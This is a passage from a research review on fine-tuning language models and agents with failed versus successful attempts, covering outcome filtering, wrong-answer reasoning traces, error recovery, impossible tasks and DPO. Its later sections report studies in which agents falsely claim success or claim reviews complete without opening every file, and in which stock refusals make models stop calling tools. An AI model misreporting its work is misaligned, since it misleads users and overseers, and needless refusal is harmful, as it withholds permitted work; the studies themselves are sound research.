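Differences between teachers and students can't fully explain these results, because filtering helped Slinko and colleagues' weak student but hurt the equally weak students of Cheng and Pi. The quality of the tests may also matter. SWE-smith plants bugs in working projects and uses the projects' own tests, whereas language models wrote the tests for the other two datasets. But an agent also wrote the tests for Wu and colleagues, where filtering did no harm.

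The amount of data matters too, particularly the number of different tasks. When Wu and colleagues doubled a set of 17,600 unfiltered attempts by adding new environments, the score rose from 53.2 to 56.0. Adding a second solution to each existing task raised it only to 53.9. Discarding failures can therefore lower the score when the teacher attempts each task only once, because each discarded failure removes a task from the training data. But training on their 25,400 successes worked as well as training on 35,100 unfiltered attempts, so a success was probably slightly more useful than an average attempt.

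Finally, several recent projects have found that passing the tests is a rather crude criterion for choosing training data. *SWE-Master* (2026) trained only on correct attempts, and its resolve rate rose from 54.2% to 57.8% when it also left out tasks that the teacher always solved. *ClawTrack* (2026) compared training on 5,000 random successes with training on the 5,000 attempts that scored highest for how the agent worked. The high-scoring attempts produced the better model at all three model sizes.

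*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) tested the two criteria separately and together, for agents that fine-tune other models. Filtering by outcome alone gave an overall score of 26.13, filtering by the agent's behaviour alone gave 30.66, and requiring both gave 53.29. The gap is so large that a study using "filtered" data provides little evidence about the value of discarding failures unless it also reports what else the filter removed.

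## Why do reasoning traces with wrong answers teach almost as well?

Several teams have trained models on reasoning traces (a model's written solutions to mathematics problems) that an outcome filter rejects because the final answer is wrong. These models improved nearly as much as models trained on the traces the filter keeps, partly because a solution with a wrong answer can still consist mostly of sound reasoning. But rejected traces also tend to come from harder problems, and in one of the main studies most of them may not have been wrong.

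### Right and wrong answers to the same problems

In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B attempt 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each, producing 22,222 correct traces and 25,778 incorrect ones. They trained separate student models on each set and averaged each student's accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Student | Before training | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
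|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 |

Across these runs and a second series with a different training loss, students trained on incorrect traces reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct traces. This slightly overstates how much they learned, because the students had some accuracy before training, but their improvement was still 94.7% as large. On tests of science, general knowledge and programming, the two groups were about a point apart on average. The result was similar when Gemma 3, a model from another family, wrote the traces.

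The set of traces with wrong answers was 16% larger, which gave the models trained on it somewhat more training. The two sets also weren't matched problem by problem, so the wrong-answer set contained more attempts at hard problems.

Yu and colleagues also tested what happens when correct traces are scarce. Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 20.4% after training on 512 correct traces, and 26.4% when they added five incorrect traces for each correct one. The second run had six times as much data and about six times as many training steps, since the number of passes over the data was the same. The result shows that adding incorrect traces is much better than adding nothing, which matters for problems that a teacher rarely solves, but it doesn't show that they are as good as additional correct traces. The benefit shrank as the number of correct traces grew.

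### Learning the form of a solution

Yu and colleagues explain their results with the Behavioral Hypothesis, that a student mainly learns how to organise knowledge it already has. Under this hypothesis, the student learns to break a problem into steps, connect them and keep going to the end, and learns much less from the particular facts and answers in the traces.

One of their examples is the product 8/4 × 12/8 × 16/12 × … × 2008/2004. Each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving 2008/4, which is 502. The teacher's correct trace rewrites the factors as (n+1)/n, starting from n = 1. Its incorrect trace uses the same form but starts from n = 2 and gets 503/2. In both traces, the teacher finds the pattern, writes out the terms and cancels them, so a student can learn nearly the same method from either.

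The scores for repeated attempts support this account. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B-Base succeeded in 6.9% of its attempts, but given 16 attempts it solved 50.5% of the problems at least once. Training on correct traces raised these figures to 26.5% and 57.5%, and training on incorrect ones raised them to 25.9% and 56.1%. So the model mostly became more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. Some of what it learned may have been just to finish a solution and put the answer where the grading program checks.

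In one of two further tests, Yu and colleagues gave the students the training problems again. Qwen3-4B-Base's score rose from about 13% to 34.6% after training only on wrong solutions to these problems, and to 36.4% after training on correct ones. The improvement suggests that the student hadn't memorised the wrong answers, which would have lowered its score. This evidence is limited, though, because 16 attempts at a problem can end in several different wrong answers, leaving no single one to memorise.

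The other test used only problems that the student could already solve. Qwen3-8B-Base answered 444 problems correctly in at least seven of eight attempts, and Qwen3-14B-Base answered 643. Each training set included many traces per problem, to match the size of the earlier sets. The students improved about as much as they did after training on the random 3,000 problems. They already had the answers, so learning new ones can't explain much of that gain. This is good evidence about what students learn from traces in general, but the test doesn't compare right traces with wrong ones.

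### When the reasoning itself is bad

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that many of their incorrect traces were nearly correct, because a competent teacher wrote them. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of errors. The teacher, Gemma-2-27B-IT, attempted each problem 64 times, and the researchers randomly picked one correct and one incorrect trace where both existed. At least 4,385 of the MATH benchmark's 7,500 training problems appear in both the correct and incorrect sets, so the sets are more closely matched in difficulty than in most such comparisons.

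The table gives the accuracy of one student, Gemma-2-2B, in per cent. MBPP is a set of short programming tasks. In Countdown, the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target, and there are no human-written solutions.

| Task | Human solutions | Incorrect traces | Correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| GSM8K | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| MBPP | 22 | 26 | 29 |
| Countdown | – | 16 | 36 |

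On all three tasks that had human solutions, students trained on incorrect traces scored higher than students trained on correct human solutions. Chandra and colleagues attribute this to style, since text from a similar model is closer to what the student would write. When they had the teacher paraphrase the human solutions to MATH, the student's score rose from 17% to 20%.

But the last two columns are the relevant comparison for the outcome filter, and training on correct traces usually gives the higher score there. The four-point gap on MATH held up over five training runs, which averaged 22.3% with correct traces and 18.3% with incorrect ones. The reversal on GSM8K is small and rests on only 594 traces of each kind.

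Countdown shows the largest difference. In one problem, the teacher had to make 57 from 50, 42, 63 and 86. It found (86 − 50) + 63 − 42 in one attempt, but in another it submitted 86 − 42 + 50 − 63, which equals 31. A wrong solution to an algebra problem may still demonstrate most of the method, but in Countdown the whole difficulty is finding an expression that hits the target and checking it. A student that imitates the second attempt learns to stop searching too early. Two other students showed gaps of 16 and 17 points on this task.

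Chandra and colleagues also had the teacher write deliberately bad solutions that were fluent and went step by step but used invented formulas. One of these, for a question about how many lemons go into a quantity of lemonade, multiplies by the square root of the number of lemons. Replacing a quarter of the correct MATH traces with these solutions cut the student's score from 23% to 18%. Training only on the bad solutions cut it to 8%, below the 12% the student scored before any training.

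The harm done by the invented formulas limits the idea that students learn form and not facts, because it shows that the layout of a solution is not enough. It seems to matter that most individual steps are valid, and the final answer is an unreliable sign of that. Chandra and colleagues read ten incorrect and ten correct traces from this teacher. They judged that six of the incorrect traces had only minor problems and that four of the correct ones contained bad reasoning. In one counting problem, the teacher reached the right total of 9 only because it counted the same three cases three times and missed six others.

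### A fifteen-point advantage for wrong answers

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning from Mistakes* that incorrect traces can even be much better than correct ones. They used Qwen3-8B as the teacher and trained students on about 3,600 correct or 3,600 incorrect mathematics traces. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 53.5 on mathematics after 20 passes over either set. On general reasoning (MMLU, MMLU-Pro and BBH), it scored 51.4 after training on the correct traces, 66.2 after training on the incorrect ones and 65.6 after training on both together. All five students they tried scored 10 to 15 points higher on these general reasoning tests when trained on incorrect traces rather than correct ones.

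Tian and colleagues argue that correct solutions resemble each other, so a student soon overfits to them, while errors are varied and push it towards habits that work more widely. Part of their evidence concerns entropy, a measure of how undecided a model is about its next token:

H = −(sum over possible tokens of p(token) × log p(token))

Entropy is zero when the model is certain and grows as it spreads probability over more tokens. In the reasoning part of its own solutions, the student trained on incorrect traces had an average entropy of 1.01 on mathematics and 0.92 on other tasks, compared with 0.75 and 0.67 for the student trained on correct traces. The student trained on incorrect traces also wrote "wait", "maybe" and "but" more often. On unfamiliar tasks, it became more certain when it moved from reasoning to its answer, while the other student became less certain.

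They interpret this as broader exploration followed by a firm choice. That may be right, but harder problems or more varied phrasing in the training data could also raise entropy, so the measurement doesn't show that errors caused the increase. If errors did teach exploration, students trained on them should solve more problems when given many attempts. Tian and colleagues found this on unfamiliar tasks. But in the mathematics tests by Yu and colleagues, all four students solved slightly fewer problems in 16 attempts after ordinary SFT on incorrect traces.

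Tian and colleagues also turned their explanation into a training method, Gain-based Loss Weighting (GLOW). It keeps every trace, right or wrong, and gives more weight to those on which the student is making little progress. After each pass over the data, it measures how far the loss on a trace has fallen and sets the weight accordingly:

Δ = loss in the previous pass − loss in this pass

w = α × (1 − σ(β × Δ))

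Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, α sets the overall scale, and β sets the sensitivity to changes in loss. With β at 12, one of the values they tried, a trace whose loss hasn't changed gets a weight of 0.5α, and one whose loss has fallen by 0.1 gets 0.23α. All weights are 1 in the first pass.

Trained on the same mixture, Qwen2.5-7B scored 55.2 on mathematics with GLOW and 52.7 with ordinary SFT. On general reasoning, it scored 67.3 with GLOW and 65.6 with SFT. Early in training, most of the traces with the largest weights were incorrect. GLOW still trains the student to imitate them, unlike reinforcement learning methods that penalise failures. The gain is evidence that the weighting helps, but Tian and colleagues report no run that applies it to correct traces alone, so there is little evidence about whether the incorrect ones were needed.

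### Were the wrong answers wrong?

Tian and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro assign each incorrect trace to one of nine error categories. It placed 2,599 of the 3,660 mathematics traces (71%) in "Evaluation System", which the prompt in their appendix divides into "Incorrect Ground Truth" and "Correct Answer Parsing Error". By Gemini's classification, then, the reference answer was wrong or the grading program had misread a correct answer in these cases. Formatting mistakes by the teacher had a separate category, which held at most 57 traces.

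Gemini may have marked too many traces correct, because it was given the teacher's full reasoning, and a confident argument can lead a judge to reject a correct reference answer. But even if a third of these 2,599 judgements were wrong, nearly half of the "incorrect" traces would still have had correct answers.

The source of the problems makes a high rate of grading failures plausible. Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues (2025), in *AIMO-2 Winning Solution*, built the collection from posts on a mathematics forum. For 190,000 of the 540,000 problems, a language model extracted the answer from the discussion. The other 350,000 were proofs that a model rewrote as questions with a definite answer, or problems where it found no answer in the posts. For these, Moshkov and colleagues treated the most common answer among several model-written solutions as correct. A trace can therefore be marked incorrect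 because it disagrees with a mistaken majority.

This undermines the claim that the variety of errors helped, since most of the traces fell into a category that isn't a reasoning error. It also gives a simple explanation for the tie on mathematics, where both students may have learned mainly from correct solutions. But it doesn't explain the 15-point gap on general reasoning. If most traces in both sets were correct, the sets must have differed in some other way.

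On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from law to medicine, Qwen2.5-7B scored 73.4 after training on correct answers to MMLU's own training questions, 73.1 after training on incorrect mathematics traces and 61.0 after training on correct mathematics traces. Mathematics traces contain very little law or medicine, so the model must already have contained the knowledge needed to score about 73. The version trained on correct mathematics traces probably failed to use or express that knowledge. It may have given its answers in a form that the grader couldn't read, as seems to have happened with Playpen's models on MMLU-Pro. Answers that are hard to grade would be more common in the incorrect set, and training on them may have helped the model stay able to present answers in different forms, though nobody has tested this explanation.

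The large advantage for wrong answers also didn't appear in the other large study, so it isn't a general rule. Yu and colleagues trained the same Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on MMLU-Pro, where it scored 50.6 after correct traces and 48.7 after incorrect ones, compared with 32.7 and 53.7 in the experiment by Tian and colleagues. Yu and colleagues used about six times as many traces and passed over them three times instead of 20, so training on correct traces may do this damage only when a small set is repeated many times.

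Tian and colleagues also trained students on traces from MMLU, where Gemini attributed only 23% of the incorrect traces to grading failures and nearly half to errors of logic. All four Qwen students scored 2 to 5 points higher on general reasoning when trained on the correct traces than on the incorrect ones. On mathematics, which was now the unfamiliar subject, the incorrect traces still led to scores about 2 points higher on average. This is roughly what one would expect if genuine errors harm training slightly and the larger effect in the mathematics experiment had another cause.

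### Harder problems and longer traces

Problem difficulty is the most obvious alternative explanation. Correct traces come disproportionately from easy problems and incorrect ones from hard problems, so the benefit of training on harder problems may cancel out any harm from the wrong answers. Hard problems also tend to produce longer traces. Tian and colleagues dropped traces over 8,192 tokens but don't report matching the correct and incorrect sets by problem, difficulty or length.

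Either factor can raise scores on its own. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments in *OpenThoughts* on how to build training data for reasoning models. Selecting the questions that a language model rated hardest, or answered at greatest length, raised mathematics and programming scores by about 4 to 6 points over random selection.

Guha and colleagues also tested ways of filtering answers. They generated 63,200 answers, applied each filter, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 of those that remained. For mathematics, the average score was 41.6 with randomly selected answers, 40.0 with answers verified by a GPT model, and 41.9 with all 63,200. The random and verified sets were the same size, so the loss of data can't explain why verification failed to help. However, the verified answers may have come from easier questions, and a language model's approval is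 a less reliable test than a known answer. No filter for mathematics, programming or science clearly beat using every answer, and the researchers left filtering out.

In *OpenCodeReasoning*, Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025) give the clearest example of problem difficulty mattering more than correctness. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on solutions that DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, wrote for competitive programming problems. Trained on 151,251 solutions that passed their tests, the Qwen model scored 47.0 on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems. It scored 52.3 when trained on the same number of failing solutions, and 54.1 when trained on all 445,618 solutions. On CodeContests, another benchmark, training on passing and failing solutions gave nearly equal scores of 15.3 and 15.5.

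Ahmad and colleagues found that the failing solutions came from harder problems. They concluded that a wide range of problems mattered more than correct solutions, and kept the failures in their dataset. For the next version of the dataset, *OpenCodeReasoning-II* (2025) describes format and syntax checks that removed very few solutions.

Difficulty is a less convincing explanation for the near-tie between correct and wrong traces that Yu and colleagues found. In their experiments, easy problems worked about as well as a random mixture, and 500 problems with many traces each worked about as well as 16,000 with a few each. Trace length probably didn't matter much either, since students trained on correct and wrong traces wrote solutions of similar length. Students do seem to tolerate small errors. But in the comparison with the best-balanced problems, which Chandra and colleagues ran on MATH,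 correct traces did better by four points, so wrong answers probably do some harm that harder problems can mask.

### Why agents may be different

A mistake in a mathematics trace changes nothing outside the text. If a model starts a product from the wrong index, the problem is unchanged and the remaining steps still show a valid method. But when an agent deletes a configuration file or edits the wrong part of a program, every later command runs on the altered system. The rest of the transcript then shows the agent dealing with problems it created, which may have little to do with the original task.

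Havrilla and Iyer, cited by Chandra and colleagues, found that language models tolerate many isolated errors in their training data but are very sensitive to errors that spoil all the steps that follow. An agent's mistakes can easily spoil later steps in this way. Imitating them also does more harm than imitating a slip in arithmetic, which makes one answer wrong, because a student model that copies a deletion may destroy something.

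The failed attempts in these studies were also unusually well formed. Tian and colleagues set their length limit so that every trace would be complete. Chandra and colleagues kept only failed programs that compiled and failed Countdown attempts that followed the rules. In the dialogue games, such attempts would count as lost, not aborted. Failed agent runs can also include endless loops and unusable commands.

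## What can a model not learn from successes alone?

Discarding failed attempts can remove whole situations from the training data, even if those attempts make only slightly worse examples than successful ones. When a model is fine-tuned only on successes, its training data contains no attempts at tasks its teacher never solved. The data may include few examples of an agent correcting a mistake, and usually includes none of an agent reporting that a task can't be done. The evidence that these omissions matter is strongest for unsolved tasks and weakest for impossible ones.

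### Tasks that the teacher never solves

In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined a popular collection of model-written solutions to the MATH benchmark's training problems. Solutions with wrong final answers had been filtered out. At the hardest level, 51.1% of the problems had no new correct solution. That level had the most problems in the original benchmark but supplied only 10.5% of the solutions in the collection.

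The simplest remedy is to make more attempts. DeepSeekMath-7B-RL could solve 90% of a sample of MATH problems at least once when given more than 100 attempts at each. Tong and colleagues used it as the teacher to build two datasets of about 590,000 correct solutions each. For the first, they sampled until each problem had 40 correct solutions or they reached a limit on attempts. For the second, they collected more solutions for problems that the teacher failed more often, up to 192 for the hardest.

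They compared these two datasets with a third of the same size, from the same teacher and problems, but with an equal number of attempts per problem. All three contained only correct solutions, so the comparison isolates the effect of how the examples are spread across problems. Favouring hard problems raised Llama-3-8B's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 35.2 to 39.7, and Mistral-7B's from 34.3 to 38.8. Two models that were already stronger at mathematics gained only about a point. Adding a single correct solution for each missing problem did little for scores on MATH, so hard problems seem to need many examples.

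The sampling took about 150 million attempts, which is feasible for short solutions from a small model but not for software agents. In *FailForge* (Lv, E and colleagues, 2026), Kimi-K2.6 attempted 2,401 software repair tasks five times each and failed every time on 832. Five more attempts at each of those solved only 119, and the paper's figures imply about 3.5 million tokens per attempt.

FailForge uses the failures to write advice for another try. For each unsolved task, an agent reads the failed transcripts, the test output and the correct patch, which is available because developers have already fixed these bugs. It writes a short "skill" covering when the advice applies, which constraints a correct fix must meet, which pitfalls to avoid and in what order to investigate. A second model, GPT-5.4, rejects any skill that would let a reader reconstruct the patch. The teacher attempts the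 task again with the skill in its context. If it succeeds, the researchers delete the skill from the transcript and add the rest to the training data. STaR's rationalization also removed its hint before training, but its hint was the correct answer.

Lv and colleagues compared this with two other ways of using five more attempts on each unsolved task: retrying without guidance and retrying with a hint about the specific bug. Each approach used roughly 13 to 15 billion teacher tokens in total. The table shows the percentage of issues that each of two Qwen3.5 students resolved on the first attempt.

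| Training data | Tasks recovered | Verified, 4B | Verified, 9B | Multilingual, 4B | Multilingual, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.0 | 61.2 | 35.7 | 47.0 |
| Successes from the first five attempts | – | 59.6 | 63.6 | 52.3 | 59.7 |
| The same, plus unguided attempts | 119 | 63.0 | 66.4 | 55.7 | 61.3 |
| The same, plus attempts with hints | 352 | 63.8 | 65.2 | 51.7 | 60.7 |
| The same, plus attempts with skills | 218 | 66.2 | 67.2 | 55.7 | 61.3 |

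Adding the tasks recovered with skills raised all four scores. It's less clear that attempts guided by skills make better training data than unguided retries. Their advantage was 3.2 points for the smaller student on Verified, 0.8 for the larger one, and nothing on Multilingual. The smaller student's Verified score rose 3.4 points with the 119 tasks recovered without guidance and 6.6 with the 218 recovered with skills, almost the same gain per task. The skills may help mainly by recovering more tasks for the same money.

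Hints recovered the most tasks but produced weaker students. One plausible reason is that an agent with a hint goes straight to the bug, so a student that can't see the hint learns little about how to find bugs. Consistent with this, removing GPT-5.4's check let the skills give away more of the solution, and the smaller student's score fell from 66.2 to 63.6, about the same as with hints.

Lv and colleagues also swapped some of the original successes for an equal number of recovered ones, which raised the smaller student's score from 59.6 to 63.8. The gain therefore doesn't depend on having more data, and the recovered transcripts were more useful for training than the ones they replaced.

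The easier tasks seem to have taught the smaller student to check the problem before editing, but not how to choose which files to edit. After ordinary success-only fine-tuning, it checked the problem first in 94.0% of its attempts, up from 76.2%. But on issues it failed to resolve, the share of its edited files that needed changing went from 38% to 33%, compared with 45% after training with the recovered tasks. This comparison is rough because the sets of unresolved issues differ.

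FailForge still left 614 tasks without a successful attempt. It works best when the correct patch is available, although withholding the patch from the agent that writes the skills only lowered the score to 64.2.

### Starting again from the middle of a failure

A failed attempt can also provide a better starting point. In *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning*, Lan, Bai and colleagues (2025) used WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent has to find and buy a product that fits a description. GPT-4 solved only about 35% of the training tasks, and after several rounds of success-only fine-tuning, a student model still could not solve about half of the rest. The student often bought something from the first page of results even when nothing there was suitable. GPT-4 had sometimes turned to the next page in these tasks but then failed for another reason, so the filter discarded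 examples of the move the student needed.

Lan and colleagues recover helpful moves from failed GPT-4 transcripts by restarting the student from several evenly spaced points in each one. If the student fails from the beginning but succeeds from a later point, GPT-4's moves up to that point probably helped. The researchers then train the student on those moves, followed by the student's own successful ending.

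Llama-3-8B succeeded on 58.4% of WebShop tasks after this training, versus 53.6% after success-only fine-tuning with the same number of simulations per task. On ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, it succeeded on 68.5% versus 62.5%. Adding failed transcripts from GPT-3.5, a weaker and much cheaper model, raised the WebShop figure to 62.0%. The method works only if researchers can reset the environment to any point, which is easy in a simulated shop but often impossible on a live website.

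The same study tested the outcome filter directly. SFT on all 11,338 GPT-4 transcripts from WebShop gave a win rate of 37.2%, while SFT on only the 4,106 successes gave 46.4%. On ScienceWorld, the figures were 53.0% and 61.0%. With a random quarter of the WebShop data, both approaches gave 39.6%. Discarding the failures therefore helped in two of the three cases, but some moves in the discarded transcripts raised the scores further once Lan and colleagues had separated them from the mistakes.

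### Undoing a mistake

Lan and colleagues reproduce a failed transcript in which the task was to buy a black wall lamp. The agent opened the page for a table lamp, noticed its mistake and went back to the search. The student could complete this task from the beginning, but not when it started on the page with the wrong lamp.

An outcome filter keeps successes that include a corrected mistake, but these may be rare. Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, measured how agents fared after an error in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. They counted an action as an error if it was malformed or the environment rejected it. Qwen3-8B made at least one error in 27.0% of its episodes. It succeeded in 8.2% of those episodes and 40.1% of the others. These figures imply that an outcome filter would discard most of the episodes in which the model had to continue after an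 error, and that only about 7% of the successes it kept would contain one.

How often successful episodes contain errors can depend on the teacher. Claude Sonnet 4 made errors in 77.1% of its ALFWorld episodes but still succeeded in 27.8% of those, so more than half of its successes contained an error. A student trained on them would see many examples of an agent continuing after a rejected action.

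Agents make more errors on hard tasks and also finish fewer of them, so the low success rate after errors doesn't prove that the errors caused the failures. To isolate the effect of errors, Wang and colleagues stopped episodes a quarter or half of the way through and inserted one to three failed actions, with their error messages, into the agent's history. These actions changed nothing in the simulated house, and the agent had as many moves left as before. One inserted failure lowered the success rate by 4.3 to 4.7 percentage points, and three lowered it by 8.2 to 8.8.

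Much of this drop came from making the history longer. Three neutral turns of the same length lowered success by 5.6 to 5.9 points. Across all the settings, failed actions lowered success by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral text did, so the errors themselves had a modest effect. These results don't show how success-only fine-tuning would change that effect.

Wang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to discourage errors. Their method, Tool-Feedback Advantage Shaping (TFAS), compares attempts at the same task in the way GRPO does, but it scores each attempt on both success and the share of its tool calls that ran properly:

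combined advantage = (1 − λ) × success advantage + λ × validity advantage

An advantage is a score relative to the group's average, and λ sets the balance between the two. Even when every attempt at a task fails, the model can learn from the attempts with fewer errors.

In ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B succeeded in 31.4% of episodes before training, 31.2% after reinforcement learning on success alone, and 41.2% after TFAS. After TFAS, the model made errors in 15.8% of episodes and succeeded in 52.4% of those. These figures imply that it succeeded in about 39% of its error-free episodes, roughly the same as before training. Most of the improvement came from episodes with an error, in which successes rose from about 2% to 8% of all episodes.

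The apparent improvement in recovery may be due to the remaining errors being less serious. TFAS rewards avoiding errors and has no separate reward for correcting them. In one of the six experiments, which trained a 4-billion-parameter model to read charts, overall accuracy was 5 points higher with TFAS than with reinforcement learning on success alone, but the success rate after an error was almost 9 points lower.

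Lan and colleagues train recovery more directly. They look for the first point in a failed transcript from which the student can no longer succeed, although it succeeded from the point before. If they have a successful continuation from there, they train the student on it and mask everything earlier, including the mistake. The gains they report come from training on both these examples and the ones from unsolved tasks, so the contribution of each is unknown.

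### Joining wrong attempts to a right one

For mathematics, Deng and colleagues construct the mistake and its correction from separate attempts. Their method, TrajFusion, places one or more wrong solutions before a correct one, with a fixed sentence of reflection after each wrong solution. The number of wrong solutions depends on how often the teacher failed and how varied its wrong answers were:

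k = min(k_max, α × r × u)

Here r is the share of attempts that were wrong, u is the number of different wrong answers, α is a scaling factor, and k_max is an upper limit. The result is converted to a whole number. If 8 of 16 attempts were wrong and gave four different answers, then with α at 1 the example would include two wrong solutions. Deng and colleagues choose the shortest solution for each of the most common wrong answers. If the teacher made no mistakes, the example contains only the correct solution.

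TrajFusion uses ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the whole sequence, so unlike a method that masks harmful steps, it trains the model to write the wrong solutions as well as the reflection and the correct solution.

Deng and colleagues compared TrajFusion with success-only fine-tuning on the same problems and the same correct solutions. With 15,000 examples, TrajFusion raised the average score over six mathematics benchmarks from 27.9 to 34.0 for LLaMA3-8B and from about 45.8 to 48.8 for DeepSeekMath-7B. With 100,000 examples, the gains were about 2 to 3 points.

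This is good evidence that adding the wrong attempts helped, though not necessarily because the model learned to correct errors. The gain could also come from the extra text in the fused examples, or from the trained model being able to make more than one attempt before answering. Joining two correct solutions would have been a useful control. The choice of errors mattered too. With the same average number of wrong solutions per example, LLaMA3-8B scored 43.2 on MATH when the wrong solutions had different answers and 40.7 when they all gave the most common wrong answer.

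TrajFusion can't help with problems the teacher never solves. It would also be hard to apply directly to agents, because their mistakes can change the environment, and a successful transcript that began from the original state would then no longer fit. Lan and colleagues avoid this problem by restarting from the changed state.

### Reporting that a task can't be done

An agent asked to pay an invoice but given no payment tool should stop and explain why. If a benchmark contains only solvable tasks, stopping always counts as failure, so none of the kept transcripts will show it. Keeping the failures wouldn't necessarily help, because they may end in false claims of success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that agents that explicitly signal when they have finished made such claims in 75.8% of their failures on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps.

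No experiment described here compares success-only with all-attempts training on impossible tasks, so the idea that success-only fine-tuning makes agents worse at stopping is an inference, though a reasonable one.

Models often continue with tasks they cannot complete. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) made 1,036 tasks impossible by removing tools that every successful attempt had used. They told nine models to judge whether each task was feasible before starting, and to stop if it wasn't. Averaged over four benchmarks, the rate at which models wrongly continued ranged from 23.5% for GPT-5.5 to 73.9% for Qwen3.5-9B. On the impossible instructions in *WindowsWorld* (2026), a benchmark of office work across several programs, the best agent succeeded only 25% of the time.

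Agents also misreport work that they could have done. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files that fitted in their context windows. In 67.9% of runs, the agent didn't open every file. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed that its review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. These models went through many kinds of training, so we can't infer from these results how much of the problem comes from filtering by outcome.

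Experiments that change the training data provide more direct evidence. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on solvable mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before this training and 8% afterwards. Replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, and rewarding "I don't know" on those, raised the refusal rate after training to 85%. Accuracy on five sets of answerable problems fell by 0 to 7 points.

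After training only on mathematics, the same model declined 99% of unanswerable factual questions, up from 9%. The factual test had no answerable questions, so some of this increase may be excessive caution. The method also used reinforcement learning, which could affect refusals differently from SFT.

For SFT, *Hammer* (2024) reports a similar trade-off in a simpler setting. Fine-tuning small models on examples of correct function calls made them better at choosing a function but worse at recognising when no available function was suitable. The remedy was to add 7,500 examples with the correct function removed and an empty list as the right answer. *Recognizing Limits* (2024) found that about 7.5% of an ordinary training set consisted of tasks a language model couldn't carry out. Training the model to refuse those tasks worked better than adding new impossible ones, apparently because the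 original examples, if left unchanged, still taught it to attempt tasks it couldn't do.

Poorly chosen refusals can also do harm. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, fine-tuned small models on a mixture that included public examples of tool use. Some contained stock refusals, and leaving them in cut a model's accuracy on one group of function-calling tests from 88.0% to 31.4%, because the model stopped calling tools. Removing them brought accuracy back to 84.8% but made the model less willing to decline when it should.

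Kovalenko and Redchych then tried adding their own examples of refusals. Examples in which the necessary tool was missing didn't teach the model to decline requests unrelated to its tools. Examples in which a tool only looked suitable restored that ability, but made the model less reliable at asking for confirmation before irreversible actions. A training set therefore probably needs several kinds of impossible task, with stopping marked as success so that an outcome filter keeps these examples.

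## Can failed episodes be used as contrasts instead?

Researchers can mask the bad steps in a failed attempt, restart from partway through it, or join it to a success, but the training that follows is still imitation. Preference training and reinforcement learning instead make failed attempts less likely. This helps only if the probability taken from a bad episode moves to a better one, which doesn't always happen.

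### The DPO loss

For each pair of responses, DPO minimises

loss = −log σ(β × log[p(preferred) / p_ref(preferred)] − β × log[p(rejected) / p_ref(rejected)])

Here p is the probability under the model in training, and p_ref is the probability under a fixed reference model, usually a copy of the model from before DPO. σ is the logistic function, and β controls how close the model stays to the reference. Each log ratio measures how much more or less likely a response is under the model than under the reference. The loss falls when the preferred response's log ratio rises relative to the rejected one's.

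Each update moves the model's parameters in the direction

β × w × [∇log p(preferred) − ∇log p(rejected)]

The first term in the brackets raises the probability of the preferred response, and the second lowers that of the rejected one. The weight w starts at 0.5. It approaches 1 if the rejected response becomes much more likely relative to the preferred one, and 0 if the reverse happens, so DPO makes only small changes for pairs the model already separates clearly. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight, the model's output could degenerate.

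### When both probabilities fall

The loss depends only on the gap between the two log ratios, so it can improve while the preferred response becomes less likely. Suppose a Describer in Taboo gives one clue 20% of the time and another 10% of the time. The first led to a win and the second to a loss. With β at 1, the loss starts at log 2, or 0.69.

Suppose training cuts the probability of the winning clue from 20% to 10% and that of the losing clue from 10% to 1%. The gap between the log ratios is then log 0.5 − log 0.1 = 1.61, and the loss drops to 0.18. This is a large improvement by DPO's measure, even though the model now gives the winning clue half as often. Output that matches neither clue has grown from 70% to 89% of the total, and the loss doesn't depend on whether that output is any good. SFT on the winning clue can't fail this way, because its loss falls only when that clue becomes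 more likely.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They produced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small language model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the average probability of "No" over ten runs fell from 85% to as low as 1%, while the probability of "Yes" rose. Displacement can also be harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but much of the lost probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes".

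They argue that displacement is worst when the two responses are similar. A language model has a vector for each token, and DPO pushes the model's output in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. "No" and "Never" are similar in meaning, so the subtraction cancels much of what their vectors share. The remaining difference can point towards a word with the opposite meaning.

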